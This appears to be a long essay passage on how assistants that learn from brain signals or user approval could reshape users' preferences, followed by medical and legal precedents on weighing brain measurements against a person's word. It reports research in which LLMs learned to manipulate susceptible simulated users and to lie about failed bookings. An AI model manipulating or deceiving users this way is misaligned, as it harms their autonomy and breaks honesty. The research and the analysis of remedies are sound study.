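The mathematics of this problem predates assistants with brain decoders. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) describes a user, Alice, who asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any later requests for unhealthy food. If its training rewards her future satisfaction, the assistant may score higher by soothing her worries about her health than by encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly and is sincerely satisfied, although this outcome would have horrified her when she gave the instruction.

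Most methods for training AI assume that a person has one fixed reward function. Carroll and colleagues instead give each person a changeable cognitive state, *θ*, which covers anything that affects her evaluations, including her preferences, beliefs and emotions. Each state has its own reward function. When the assistant takes an action *a* in a situation *s*, both the situation and the person's state can change. An assistant that learns from her reactions at the time maximises

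Σ *R*(*θₜ*; *sₜ*, *aₜ*, *sₜ₊₁*)

where the sum runs over every round *t*, and *θₜ* is her state in that round. Since the assistant's actions affect *θ*, it can increase the sum by moving her into a state in which she gives higher scores. Carroll and colleagues argue that recommender systems trained to maximise clicks over time have roughly this objective.

In the paper's main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. He would score the first one at −100, but it would turn him into a conspiracy theorist who scores each later one at 100. If the system plans at least three rounds ahead, its best policy is to convert him.

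They also proved a more general result for a person with two possible states, whom the assistant can move permanently from the first to the second. If the best average score it can earn is higher after the move than without it, an assistant that looks far enough ahead always has an incentive to move her. Dana's example meets this condition if her craving never fades, because 0.9 is higher than 0.6.

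The two Bobs disagree about what the system should do, and no policy is best for both. Carroll and colleagues compared eight ways of deciding whose evaluation should count. Each either rewarded influence that people might not want or restricted the assistant so much that it would often do nothing. Their examples are very simple and use invented scores, so they show how these methods can fail but not how often they would.

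Letting the final Bob judge everything is among the worst options, because once he has been converted, he will approve of the conversion. The experiment proposed earlier for testing overrides has the same weakness. It would ask people later how satisfied they were, and by then the assistant may have had months to change what satisfies them. Researchers would need to compare these answers with those of people whose assistants had not learned from their reactions.

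### Language models that learned to manipulate

Researchers soon produced this behaviour in language models, though with simulated users. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small Meta model that had already been through safety training. They repeatedly retrained it on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings from users played by other language models.

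In one setting, users told a therapy chatbot about a temptation, such as taking drugs or stealing, and gave it a thumbs-up if it encouraged them to give in. Within a few rounds of training, it learned to encourage them. In another setting, a chatbot's booking tool failed, and the chatbot learned to tell users that the booking had succeeded.

Many real users of a therapy chatbot would not reward encouragement like this, so the researchers made only 2 per cent of the simulated users susceptible. The model learned to recognise them from hints in their background descriptions and encouraged harmful behaviour in them while treating everyone else properly. Its scores on standard tests for flattery and toxic language stayed the same. An assistant with a decoder wouldn't need such hints, since a craving reading could show which users responded to alcohol cues and on which evenings.

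The researchers also had a trained model write out its reasoning, and it almost always justified its harmful advice as good for the user. So if an assistant said it had refused Dana's wine for her own good, that would be poor evidence that it had been trained to act in her interest.

These results came from small models that are now old, and the researchers did no tests with real users. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) later analysed 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude, looking for exchanges that could distort a user's beliefs or value judgements, or lead the user to act against their own values. Severe cases of the most common kind, distorted beliefs, occurred in fewer than one in a thousand conversations.

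In a separate set of user-rated conversations, however, users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to exchanges with moderate or severe potential for such distortion. Some users sent messages that Claude had written for them and later regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". The study doesn't show that training on approval caused any of this, and some users may have wanted someone else to decide. But a company that trained a model only on those ratings would reward exchanges that users might later regret.

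The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites studies in which training models on whether they had convinced people made the models more persuasive. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) uses the term "preference laundering" for a system that seems to serve a user's wishes but has gradually shaped them to suit its own objectives. For example, a wine merchant's assistant could shape Dana's tastes this way and still truthfully say that she had asked for every bottle.

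### Neuroadaptive overfitting

The gate that Nagarajan proposed in September 2026 is partly meant to prevent neuroadaptive overfitting, which is this problem as it affects brain interfaces. Nagarajan defines it in a way that researchers could test. It occurs when a change in the AI's assistance, *a*, has two effects at once:

Δ*P*(*a*) > 0 while Δ*G*(*a*) < 0

Here *P* is a short-term measure of success, such as speed or ease, and *G* is a lasting goal that the user or a clinician set beforehand. For Dana, *P* could be the decoder's score for each evening's suggestion, and *G* could be the number of evenings a week without wine. If the average score rose from 0.6 to 0.9 while her wine-free evenings fell from five to three, both inequalities would hold.

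The definition also requires the assistance to have adapted to the user over repeated interactions. A system that helped too much from the first day and never changed would have a different fault. The term doesn't cover damage caused only by decoding errors either.

Nagarajan's examples come mostly from medicine. A system that completes sentences for someone who cannot speak might learn that the person quickly accepts fluent suggestions. The person would then communicate faster, but the sentences would drift from what they meant. A robotic arm might reach its target more often because the software had taken over most of the movement, leaving its user with less control. After a stroke, a patient might finish an exercise more easily with help but recover less, because effort and mistakes are part of learning to move again. A brain stimulator might adapt in ways that relieve symptoms immediately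 but reduce safety or lasting benefit.

Nagarajan presents these as risks to investigate and has not measured them in users. The definition is useful partly because somebody must choose *G* before the system starts to adapt. Otherwise the system's makers could wait for the results and report whichever long-term measure had improved.

### How far brain responses and preferences can move

The argument so far assumes that a system can change what people want by acting on a brain signal. *Differential Activation Patterns in the Same Brain Region* (Shibata, Watanabe and colleagues, 2016) provides the most direct evidence. Participants rated 400 faces from 1 to 10. For each person, the researchers then trained an fMRI decoder to estimate the ratings from activity in the cingulate cortex, a region on the inner side of each half of the brain.

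Over the next three days, 24 of the participants lay in the scanner and looked at 15 faces they had rated as neutral. After each face, they tried to make a green disc grow by somehow regulating their brain activity, and larger discs earned them more money. For 12 people, the disc grew when their activity resembled the pattern for faces they liked, and for the other 12, when it resembled the pattern for faces they disliked. This technique is called *decoded neurofeedback*.

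Afterwards, the first group liked the 15 faces more than before and the second group liked them less. Neither group changed its ratings of 15 other neutral faces left out of the training. Six other people saw the same faces without neurofeedback, and their ratings didn't change either. Among the 24 people who received neurofeedback, those whose decoded activity had shifted further changed their ratings more, with a correlation of 0.78, or 0.57 after allowing for the difference between the two groups. None of them worked out what the disc measured, and their guesses about which group they had been in were no better than chance.

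This was a small study of faces that people had no strong feelings about, and the researchers tested the effect only 20 minutes after the training. It would probably be harder to change Dana's mind about something she cares about. But the result suggests that asking her might not reveal the change. If an assistant had made her like a wine more in this way, she would sincerely say that she liked it, and the decoder's output would match what she said.

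Researchers can also change brain activity with pictures or text. In *NeuroVolve*, Chen, Jamison and colleagues (2025) used an AI model of the brain's responses to design images that would raise or lower activity in the amygdala, a structure involved in emotion. Six new people then viewed the images in a scanner. Compared with neutral photographs, the images meant to raise activity did so, but those meant to lower it had no statistically significant effect. The images that raised activity were mostly faces with strong expressions. Ordinary photographs the model picked from a collection of 72,000 worked as well as the designed images, so an assistant might only need a large stock of pictures to choose from.

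Tuckute, Sathe and Srikant (2024) report a similar result for text in *Driving and suppressing the human language network using large language models*. A model selected sentences that strongly increased or reduced activity in the language areas of people whose data had not been used to select them. However, a brain response to a picture or sentence is not a preference, and neither study tried to change what participants wanted.

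In *MindPilot* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026), ten people each memorised a target picture and then viewed a series of generated images, while software used their EEG to adjust what came next. They rated later images as more similar to the target, but the researchers left four people out of part of the analysis because their recordings were poor. In a separate test, participants rated how happy or sad each image made them feel, and the software used those ratings, without EEG, to choose the next ones. The average rating rose from 0.45 to 0.60 over ten steps. This rise doesn't show whether the software cheered people up or only found pictures that they would have liked at the start.

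Using a brain interface can change the brain. The Brighter Side of News' *New brain-computer interface lets users control a video game with their thoughts* describes a 2026 study by Erica Busch and colleagues at Yale, in which healthy young adults steered a game character from inside an fMRI scanner. When the interface relied on patterns the person's brain already used, people learned to control the character in under an hour. As they learned, their brain activity shifted towards the patterns the interface rewarded, even in areas the interface did not read. When the interface required patterns outside the brain's usual range, people could not learn the task in the same time. An assistant that learns would face similar limits, but it might not need unusual patterns, since brains produce craving easily.

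Electrical stimulation can change a person far more abruptly. *Manipulation of mental competence* (2004), a case report by the Dutch psychiatrist Albert Leentjens and colleagues, describes a 62-year-old man with severe Parkinson's disease. Three years earlier, surgeons had implanted electrodes to stimulate an area deep in his brain, and the stimulation had made him manic. He behaved chaotically, had grandiose ideas, ran up serious debts and was no longer mentally competent. When his doctors adjusted the stimulation, his insight and judgement returned, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so severe that he was bedridden. While competent, he chose to live in a psychiatric hospital with the stimulation on rather than in a nursing home without it.

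A decoder that recorded this man's enthusiasm for spending money would have measured a real state, but one that the stimulator had caused. His doctors could find out what he wanted without the stimulator's influence by turning it down and asking him. His answer was a kind of advance authorisation, since he accepted a treatment that would leave him unable to reconsider while it was on.

His stimulator did not learn from his reactions. *A first realization of reinforcement learning-based closed-loop EEG-TMS* (Humaidan, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that combines magnetic brain stimulation from outside the head with EEG and reinforcement learning software. Such a system has both parts of the problem, a reward based on brain activity and a direct means of changing that activity.

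### Remedies

Dana's assistant won't start showing her pictures of wine if it looks only one evening ahead. But if she already craved wine for some other reason, the pictures would score 0.9 straight away, and the assistant would show them.

Training a system to consider later effects sometimes helps it avoid harmful behavior. Carroll and colleagues give the example of clickbait, which gets clicks but reduces users' later trust in the system, so only a system that considers later rounds learns to avoid it. Most of the manipulation that Williams and colleagues found came from models trained to look only one or two steps ahead. Training over as many as ten steps didn't make the models significantly more harmful, but the researchers attributed this to unstable training.

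*MONA* (2025) describes a system that maximises only its immediate reward, which includes an overseer's opinion of whether the action is a good idea in the long run. The overseer gives this opinion without waiting for the outcome, so the system can't increase its reward by influencing what happens later. An overseer who knew that pictures of wine feed cravings would rate them poorly on the first evening. The method doesn't protect against effects the overseer fails to foresee.

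**Penalties for induced change.** Over ten evenings, showing Dana the wine scores 2.6 more than serving her goal, so a penalty above 2.6 for increasing her craving would remove the incentive to show it. To apply the penalty, the makers would need to know how much of the increase the assistant caused. Carroll and colleagues define influence by comparing what happens to a person with what would have happened if the system had done nothing. Nobody can observe both outcomes, and it is unclear what doing nothing would mean for an assistant that someone uses all day.

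A penalty on every change would also prevent changes that Dana asks for, such as learning to enjoy swimming. When Carroll and colleagues prohibited influence altogether, doing nothing was the only acceptable policy in most of their examples. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) instead proposes caps on how far a system may shift a person's preferences, both at each step and in total. The cap on the total matters most, because small steps add up. At 0.01 a day, the assistant could raise Dana's craving from 0.2 to 0.9 in 70 days.

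Another rule that Carroll and colleagues compare allows influence only if every version of the person would prefer it to having no assistant. The Dana who wants to drink less and the Dana with a craving might both welcome a better alcohol-free wine, but they would disagree about the pictures. This rule is attractive because nobody has to decide which Dana is the real one. But it rules out a great deal, since when two versions of a person disagree strongly, there may be no change that both would consider an improvement.

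**A baseline recorded before use.** Dana could wear the headset for a month before the assistant starts making suggestions, and write down her goals. If its makers scored the assistant against that record, changing her reactions would not raise its score. But the record would go out of date, and an assistant that relied on it would keep following Dana's old preferences after they had changed. *HorizonBench* (2026) tested 25 leading models on long conversation histories in which life events had changed a user's preferences, and all of them sometimes answered according to an outdated preference.

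An assistant that serves someone's original goals can also change that person for the worse. In an example that Carroll and colleagues adapt from Parfit, Derek wants most of all to be a poet, but he would dislike being one. An assistant that judged everything by his original ambition would encourage him to become a poet and then keep him a poet even though he was miserable.

The baseline would be more useful as an alarm than as a target. If Dana's craving rose well above it, someone could investigate, although the cause might be winter or a bad month at work. To measure the assistant's effect, a company could have a random half of its new users start two months later and compare the two groups. This comparison could still miss the targeting that Williams and colleagues found. If the assistant raised craving by 0.5 in 2 per cent of users and had no effect on the rest, the average would rise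 by only 0.01. The company would have to look separately at the users whose cravings had increased most.

**Periods without assistance.** Nagarajan recommends reducing or withdrawing the AI's help to see which benefits last. Dana could turn off the evening suggestions for two weeks, turn them on again, and repeat this a few times. If her craving fell during each break and returned afterwards, the suggestions would probably be causing it.

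Meier and D'Sa (2025), in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, recommend something similar for patients with brain stimulators. Stimulation can affect which treatment a patient chooses, and they argue that doctors should use its reversibility to get more authentic preferences. But the state without stimulation isn't automatically the more authentic one. With stimulation off, a patient who can barely move may be in distress, which can also affect his choices.

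A break from suggestions reveals only changes that wear off. If repeated cues had made Dana's "wanting" system lastingly oversensitive, as Robinson and Berridge believe drugs can, two weeks without suggestions might make no difference. It would also be unreasonable to ask someone who speaks through a brain interface to stop using it, but its makers could switch off the part that learns from the user's reactions and leave the speech decoder running.

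**Goals set outside the loop.** Dana could set a limit, such as wine on no more than two evenings a week, and the makers could reward the assistant for helping her keep to it. They might still want to give her brain's reactions some weight. Suppose that serving her goal earns a further score of 1 each evening and showing her wine earns 0. If the brain signal has weight *w* and the goal has weight 1 − *w*, the totals over ten evenings are

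Serving her goal: 6*w* + 10(1 − *w*)

Showing her wine: 8.6*w*

The assistant does better by showing wine only if *w* is above about 79 per cent. A fairly modest weight on her stated goal would therefore protect her in this example, although the threshold would change if wine produced a much stronger signal.

An assistant can also learn to exploit a written goal. It might talk Dana into raising the limit to four evenings, or change the subject when she mentions a drink she hasn't recorded. A second model, like the guardian that Bhattacharjee and colleagues propose, could check for this. But when Williams and colleagues used another model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the booking chatbot stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of travelling instead. Dana should therefore be able to review her limit outside her conversations with the assistant,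 ideally after a break from its suggestions.

*Long-term Measurements* (2026) proposes building such long-run outcomes into training, because current methods reward immediate preferences and ignore how those preferences deteriorate over time. This would take years of data on how people change, and someone would have to decide which changes count as deterioration.

The safest choice for a shopping assistant is probably not to train it on brain signals at all. It could still use an error response to decide whether to read an order back, without learning which behaviour produces fewer error responses. The image system built by Zhang and colleagues has little opportunity to change the viewer's taste, because it uses EEG only while revising a single picture. A version that learned for months from the same person's satisfaction would have that opportunity, and its training would reward it for changing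 the person's taste.

### Whether stated instructions escape the problem

An assistant can influence what Dana says as well as what her brain does. If its makers reward it for every order, it may learn to ask "Long day?" at six o'clock because she often asks for wine in response. Her words, her purchases and her craving would then all indicate that she wants wine, and nobody could tell from them that the assistant had prompted the request.

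*DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) cites an experimental study by Sabour and colleagues in which chatbots with hidden objectives steered real people towards harmful financial and emotional decisions, even when the researchers had not told the chatbots which tactics to use.

Asking people what they want can influence them too. Kanwal and Tran point to research in which people favoured a medical treatment more when they read its survival rate than when they read the equivalent death rate. Dana might likewise give different answers to "Shall I order the wine now?" and "Do you still want the wine?" The assistant's makers should therefore fix the wording of such questions in advance, and not let the assistant learn which version leads to more orders.

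Even so, Dana has better defences against talk than against changes to her brain's responses. She can notice the six o'clock question, ask why it keeps coming up and tell the assistant to stop. The participants in the neurofeedback experiment couldn't object in this way, because they didn't know anyone was trying to change their preferences. Dana can also write down a goal and compare her requests with it, but she has no record of what her cravings would have been.

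Influence doesn't always undermine an instruction. If a friend recommends a Rioja and Dana orders it, the order is still hers. But covertly steering her towards someone else's goal makes her choice less voluntary by Feinberg's test. That doesn't mean the assistant should start refusing her orders. If its evening questions have led her to buy more wine, its makers should remove the questions, tell her what happened and let her decide what to do about the wine. Letting the assistant override her would give more control to the system that caused the problem.

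## How medicine and law treat conflicts between a person's word and a brain measurement

Doctors already treat patients whose account doesn't match a measurement of their brain or body. Which one doctors rely on depends on what they are trying to find out, and sometimes on whether the patient can give an account at all.

### Pain

Doctors measure pain mainly by asking about it. The International Association for the Study of Pain defines pain as an unpleasant sensory and emotional experience, so someone who honestly reports pain has it, even if nobody can find a cause. Insurers and courts still want an independent test, and in 2015 an American trial court admitted fMRI evidence that a person was in pain.

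That year the association set up a task force on whether brain imaging could detect chronic pain. Its 2017 paper, *Brain imaging tests for chronic pain*, by Davis, Flor and colleagues, concluded that scans were not reliable enough to support or contradict what a person says about their pain. One reason is that pain differs from *nociception*, the nervous system's response to something harmful, which doctors can detect in patients who are under anaesthetic and feel nothing. Another is that many of the brain changes found in chronic pain also occur in depression and anxiety, which makes it unreliable to infer pain from those changes, a problem known as *reverse inference*.

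The task force set seven conditions for a valid test. Among other things, the test's makers would have to define the brain pattern precisely, show how often the test is right about individuals, and include controls that catch people who are faking. The test would also have to work for the kind of patient being tested, because a scan validated on healthy volunteers might fail on people with back pain.

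A hypothetical example shows why accuracy about individuals matters. Suppose a scan is right 80 per cent of the time, and 95 of every 100 people who claim compensation for pain are honest. The scan would wrongly contradict 19 of the honest claimants and correctly contradict four of the five dishonest ones. So 19 of the 23 people it contradicted would be telling the truth.

Later guidance still puts the person's report first. When IASP revised its definition of pain in 2020, it added that a person's report of pain should be respected and that activity in sensory neurons is not enough on its own to infer pain. In *Beyond pain privacy and pain meters*, Djordjevic and Saab (2024) reject the idea that only the sufferer can know their pain, but they still want biological measurements to supplement the patient's account rather than replace it.

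A study of more than 523,000 people suggests that this is also the more accurate approach. In *Biological markers and psychosocial factors predict chronic pain conditions*, Fillingim, Tanguay-Sabourin and colleagues (2025) looked for signs of pain in blood, genes, bones and brain scans. They scored each prediction on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Biological markers scored between 0.62 and 0.87 for diagnosed conditions that often cause pain, such as gout and multiple sclerosis. For pain that people reported themselves, the markers scored only 0.50 to 0.62, and adding psychological and social factors, such as mood and sleep, raised that to between 0.71 and 0.92. These were markers of long-term pain, so the result doesn't rule out a decoder that tracks pain from moment to moment, but it shows how much a detectable illness can differ from what a person feels.

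The pain precedent supports taking Dana's word on whether she has a craving. It doesn't by itself support her request for wine, because a doctor who fully believes a patient is in pain may still refuse to prescribe an opioid. Her claim to the wine depends on whether the purchase is hers to decide.

### Depression

A patient's report doesn't settle a psychiatric diagnosis. Djordjevic and Saab point out that a psychiatrist can correct a patient who sincerely believes she is depressed, because the diagnosis also depends on signs such as weight loss and disturbed sleep. A brain measurement could become another such sign.

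In *Cingulate dynamics track depression recovery with deep brain stimulation*, Alagapan, Choi and colleagues (2023) looked for a brain signal that tracked recovery in ten people whose depression had resisted other treatments. Each received an implant that could stimulate and record from an area deep in the front of the brain. After 24 weeks of stimulation, nine had improved substantially and seven were in remission. The researchers had usable recordings from six of the ten.

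The researchers trained software on five of these patients to distinguish the first four weeks, when all five were ill, from the last four, when all five had recovered. They used this to derive a single score for each week. The score agreed more than 90 per cent of the time with an assessment based on a standard depression scale, which a trained rater had filled in after talking to the patient. They also analysed videos of the weekly interviews and found that changes in the patients' facial expressions roughly tracked the brain signal, a type of independent check that is mostly missing for devices that decode what a person wants.

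The sixth patient, whose data were not used in training, was well at the start but later relapsed. The brain signal crossed the threshold for illness in week 12, about five weeks before the ratings showed a relapse. In another patient, the signal indicated recovery well before the ratings did. The psychiatrist's notes showed that this patient's core symptoms of depression had not worsened, but growing anxiety had kept the ratings high.

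If the signal deteriorated while a patient still felt well, a clinician could see her sooner and consider stronger stimulation. If a patient felt worse but the signal looked healthy, the clinician could ask about anxiety, poor sleep or trouble at home before changing the implant's settings. Telling her that she had recovered would be a mistake, because any anxiety she had would be real and might need its own treatment.

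Nobody has yet shown that patients do better when clinicians use the signal this way. Alagapan and colleagues analysed the recordings afterwards, and each disagreement involved only one patient. They found that the signal moved towards recovery in the week after an increase in stimulation, while the patients' ratings showed no consistent change. A clinician who kept raising the voltage until the signal looked healthy might therefore improve the signal without making the patient feel better.

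### Patients who can't answer in any other way

Some patients with severe brain injuries communicate nothing that a brain measurement could contradict. *Empowering the voiceless* explains that people in a *vegetative state* have periods of wakefulness but show no sign of being aware of themselves or their surroundings. In 2006, Adrian Owen and colleagues asked one such patient to imagine playing tennis when she heard the word "tennis", and walking around her house when she heard "house". Her fMRI scans looked the same as those of healthy people doing these tasks.

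In 2010, Martin Monti, Owen and colleagues repeated the test with more patients. Four of 23 patients diagnosed as vegetative responded reliably to the instructions, according to *The Potential Role of fNIRS in Evaluating Levels of Consciousness*. One man then used the method to answer questions about his family, imagining tennis for "yes" and his house for "no". He answered five of six questions correctly, and the scan showed no clear answer to the sixth. Someone guessing would get all five right only about 3 per cent of the time.

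In these cases, the brain measurement overrode the doctors' bedside impression, not anything the patients had said. The man deliberately produced the brain signal by imagining tennis, so it counts as much as speech. Arguing from these cases that involuntary signals should outrank the words of people who can speak would misuse the precedent.

EEG can now detect such responses in intensive care. Currents' *Listening to the Injured Brain* reports that an early study at Columbia University found hidden responses to spoken commands in about 15 per cent of unresponsive patients. A later study in several hospitals found them in about a quarter, 60 of 241 patients according to HealthDay's *1 in 4 Brain Injured Patients Who Seem Unresponsive Have 'Covert' Consciousness* (2024).

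In October 2026, Jan Claassen and colleagues at Columbia published a test that lets unresponsive patients hear the effect of trying to move. Arab48's *بدون جراحة* (2026) describes how 41 patients wore headphones and EEG electrodes a few days after their injuries. A recorded voice asked them to speed up a series of tones by trying to open and close their right hand, and to slow the tones down by ceasing to try. Thirteen could control the tones, including all eight patients in whom a separate test had found hidden awareness. That test may have missed awareness in the other five, or some of them may have passed by chance.

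Four of the 13 regained consciousness before they left hospital, compared with one of the 28 who couldn't control the tones. But failing the test doesn't show that a patient is unaware, because she might have been asleep, unable to hear or too tired to keep trying.

UA.News' *About a third of patients controlled sound through a brain-computer interface* reports that the Columbia team wants to develop the system so that patients can say whether they are hungry or in pain. The Saudi newspaper Okaz adds that the researchers don't regard controlling a tone as conversation. Even a patient who could reliably signal "yes" might not have understood a question about stopping treatment, so doctors would need to ask it in several ways and check that the answers were consistent before acting on them.

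### Implants that adjust themselves

In adaptive brain stimulation, a device acts on a brain signal without waiting for the patient or the doctor. Its longest-established use is for epilepsy, where an implant detects the abnormal activity that can lead to a seizure and responds with a burst of stimulation. *Open-Loop and Closed-Loop Neuromodulation Across Neurological Disorders Toward Personalized Brain Stimulation* cites a long-term study in which seizures had fallen by about 44 per cent after one year and 75 per cent after nine.

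American regulators approved an adaptive stimulator for Parkinson's disease in February 2025. It measures a brain rhythm that tends to strengthen when the patient becomes stiff and slow. The algorithm raises the stimulation when the rhythm is strong and lowers it when the rhythm is weak. The clinician sets the thresholds and the minimum and maximum stimulation, and the algorithm adjusts the stimulation only within that range. The patient can switch the stimulation off with a hand-held controller and, if the clinician allows it, change to another programme.

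The algorithm therefore controls the stimulation from moment to moment, but within limits that the patient accepted, and she can largely opt out. It is also unlikely to contradict an instruction, because patients don't tell their implants to allow seizures, and most seizures start too quickly for the device to get the patient's input first. If the stimulation slurs a patient's speech while the signal looks ideal, her complaint is a reason for the clinician to change the settings, since the treatment is meant to help her live better, not to produce a particular brain rhythm.

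Psychiatric uses are still experimental. *Closed-loop neuromodulation* describes one person with severe depression whose implant stimulated one brain area whenever it detected a certain pattern in another. The patient had a rapid and lasting remission. *Adaptive neuromodulation dialogues* describes a trial that is comparing this approach with stimulation on a fixed schedule, without telling patients which they are getting. Patients may find it harder to judge whether such a device is working properly, because it affects the mood they would use to judge it.

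Patients differ in how they feel about sharing control with a device. Eran Klein, Sara Goering and colleagues interviewed people who had received stimulators for depression or obsessive–compulsive disorder, and reported in 2016 that control over the device was one of the patients' main concerns about adaptive versions. Frederic Gilbert and colleagues interviewed people with epilepsy who had tried an implant that only warned them when a seizure was likely. One woman felt that the device had become part of her. Another participant became depressed and said the device made them feel they had no control. So even an assistant that only reports its readings and leaves every decision to Dana could make her feel less in charge of her life.

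### When device data displace a patient's account

The philosopher Miranda Fricker coined the term *testimonial injustice* for cases in which listeners give someone's word too little credit because of prejudice about who they are. A doctor who doubts a patient's report of pain because of her history of addiction may commit this injustice even if he is polite to her.

Disbelieving someone because of a decoder isn't always unjust in this sense. If a device is known to detect drowsiness better than drivers can, and every driver has to use it, a driver who is disbelieved because of its reading has not suffered from prejudice. The injustice arises if people trust the device more than its accuracy warrants, or if they check only the groups they already distrust. Davis and colleagues warn that legal systems most often make verification technology compulsory for marginalised groups. An employer might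 accept an executive's word that she is fit to work but require a headset from a cleaner who once had a drinking problem.

A test can also help people whom others wrongly disbelieve. Some patients with chronic pain want a scan because it might prove that their condition is real. But Davis and colleagues foresee that once a test exists, judges and jurors may expect a result in every case and think badly of anyone who declines the test. A scan could then count against an honest patient whose pain it didn't detect.

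Device data can displace patients' accounts even when nobody disputes those accounts. In *Participant Engagement, Epistemic Injustice, and Early‐Phase Implanted Neural Device Research*, Levy and Feinsinger (2025) interviewed blind people testing an implant that produces a form of artificial vision. The device worked as designed, but the participants didn't find it beneficial in daily life. Several used it with a white cane and said it didn't change how they used the cane. One refused to wear the external parts outside the home. If the researchers had measured success only by the quality of the artificial vision, they would have missed how little the device helped.

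Levy and Feinsinger call it *participatory injustice* when people with relevant knowledge can't influence a shared project. In an example they borrow from the philosophers Ian James Kidd and Havi Carel, patients with rheumatic disease may speak at a committee reviewing their physiotherapy but may not vote. An assistant that asked Dana about every error response and then followed its decoder whatever she said would treat her much the same way.

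### The law on capacity and unwise choices

In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 protects people's right to make decisions that others think are bad for them. Everyone must assume that a person has the capacity to decide unless someone establishes that she lacks it, and an unwise decision is not enough to establish that. Before treating her as unable to decide, others must take all practicable steps to help her decide.

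Anyone who claims that a person lacks capacity must prove that she can't understand the relevant information, remember it for long enough, use or weigh it, or communicate a decision. They must also prove that the cause is an impairment or disturbance in the working of her mind or brain. The test applies to one decision at a time, so a person may be able to choose her dinner but not to manage a large inheritance.

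A brain scan could help to establish the disturbance, but it would not show on its own that the person can't decide. Many people with brain damage can make most of their own decisions. A craving reading would be most relevant to whether Dana can use or weigh information. If she can explain why she usually avoids wine and why she wants it tonight, that is strong evidence that she can weigh the information, whatever the decoder detects.

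English judges have upheld choices with far higher stakes. In 2015, the Court of Protection, which decides cases under the Act, ruled that a woman had capacity to refuse the kidney dialysis that would probably have saved her life. She had said her life had lost its "sparkle". In 2020, the same court considered the case of a man with a long history of serious alcohol misuse. His local authority wanted to control where he lived, partly to limit his drinking, but the judge found that it had not disproved his capacity to decide where to live.

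When someone lacks capacity, the Act requires others to decide in her best interests and to consider her past and present wishes, feelings and values. A decoded reaction might then be useful evidence, especially if she can't speak. The Act also allows communication by any means, so a reliable brain–computer interface could let an unresponsive patient show that she has capacity.

The Act is more useful as a model for an assistant than as a direct constraint on one, because it mainly governs carers, clinicians and courts that act for people who may lack capacity. A shop can refuse to sell Dana wine without showing that she can't make decisions, and a company that sells an assistant could argue that its software is only doing the same. Self-binding directives, like those in the Netherlands, are closer to what such a company would need, because they specify when an earlier decision can override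 a later one.

### What neurotechnology laws leave open

Recent laws on neurotechnology mostly govern who may collect and use brain data. Chile amended its constitution in 2021 to protect brain activity and the information it yields. In 2023, its Supreme Court applied the amendment to a headset sold by the American company Emotiv. Guido Girardi, a former senator, had bought one and objected that the company kept his brain data. The court ordered Emotiv to delete the data and told the authorities to examine the device.

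In the United States, Colorado and California added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024, and Montana and Connecticut followed in 2025. The laws differ in which data they cover and in whether a company must get consent first or only let people opt out. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a nonbinding recommendation on the ethics of neurotechnology. It calls for informed consent and for protection of mental privacy and freedom of thought, and warns against using the technology to monitor workers' productivity.

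If Dana agrees to let her assistant read her brain signals, these rules mostly don't cover what the assistant may conclude when a signal conflicts with her words. They do give her some indirect protection, because an assistant can't override her with data that she has refused to provide or has made the company delete. Consent to one use may also not cover another. A company that collected her brain data to improve music recommendations would need a separate justification for using that data to refuse her orders.

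Lavazza and Giorgi (2023), in *Philosophical foundation of the right to mental integrity*, defend a broader right, under which nobody may read or alter a person's mental states without consent. They imagine extremists who force a prisoner to convert to their religion and then use a brain scanner to check whether he means it. The scan invades his privacy, and his captors wrong him further by treating the reading as his real answer and punishing him for it. A right against unauthorised reading would protect the prisoner, but it would not settle what happens when someone consents to a reading and then disputes the result.

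Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this impairs their ability to make an informed decision and causes or is likely to cause significant harm. Its preamble mentions brain interfaces as one possible means of such manipulation. The ban could apply to an assistant that covertly encouraged a heavy drinker's craving, but one bottle of wine might not count as significant harm. It probably wouldn't apply to an assistant that openly refused Dana's order, since that wouldn't manipulate her. The Act also bans systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons.

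The EU's data protection law comes closer to regulating whether a brain measurement can override a person's word. It restricts decisions that a computer makes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on someone, and in many cases lets that person demand a human review and contest the decision. This might help a person whose bank refused a large transfer because of a brain reading, but a refused wine purchase would probably be too minor to qualify.

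None of these laws expressly bars a decoded neural state from cancelling an instruction from a person able to make the decision. A law that did could also adopt the task force's advice on pain scans, that nobody should draw conclusions from a person's refusal to take a test unless the test is highly accurate. Under such a law, if Dana took off her headset before ordering wine, the assistant could not treat the missing reading as a sign of craving unless she had agreed to that rule.
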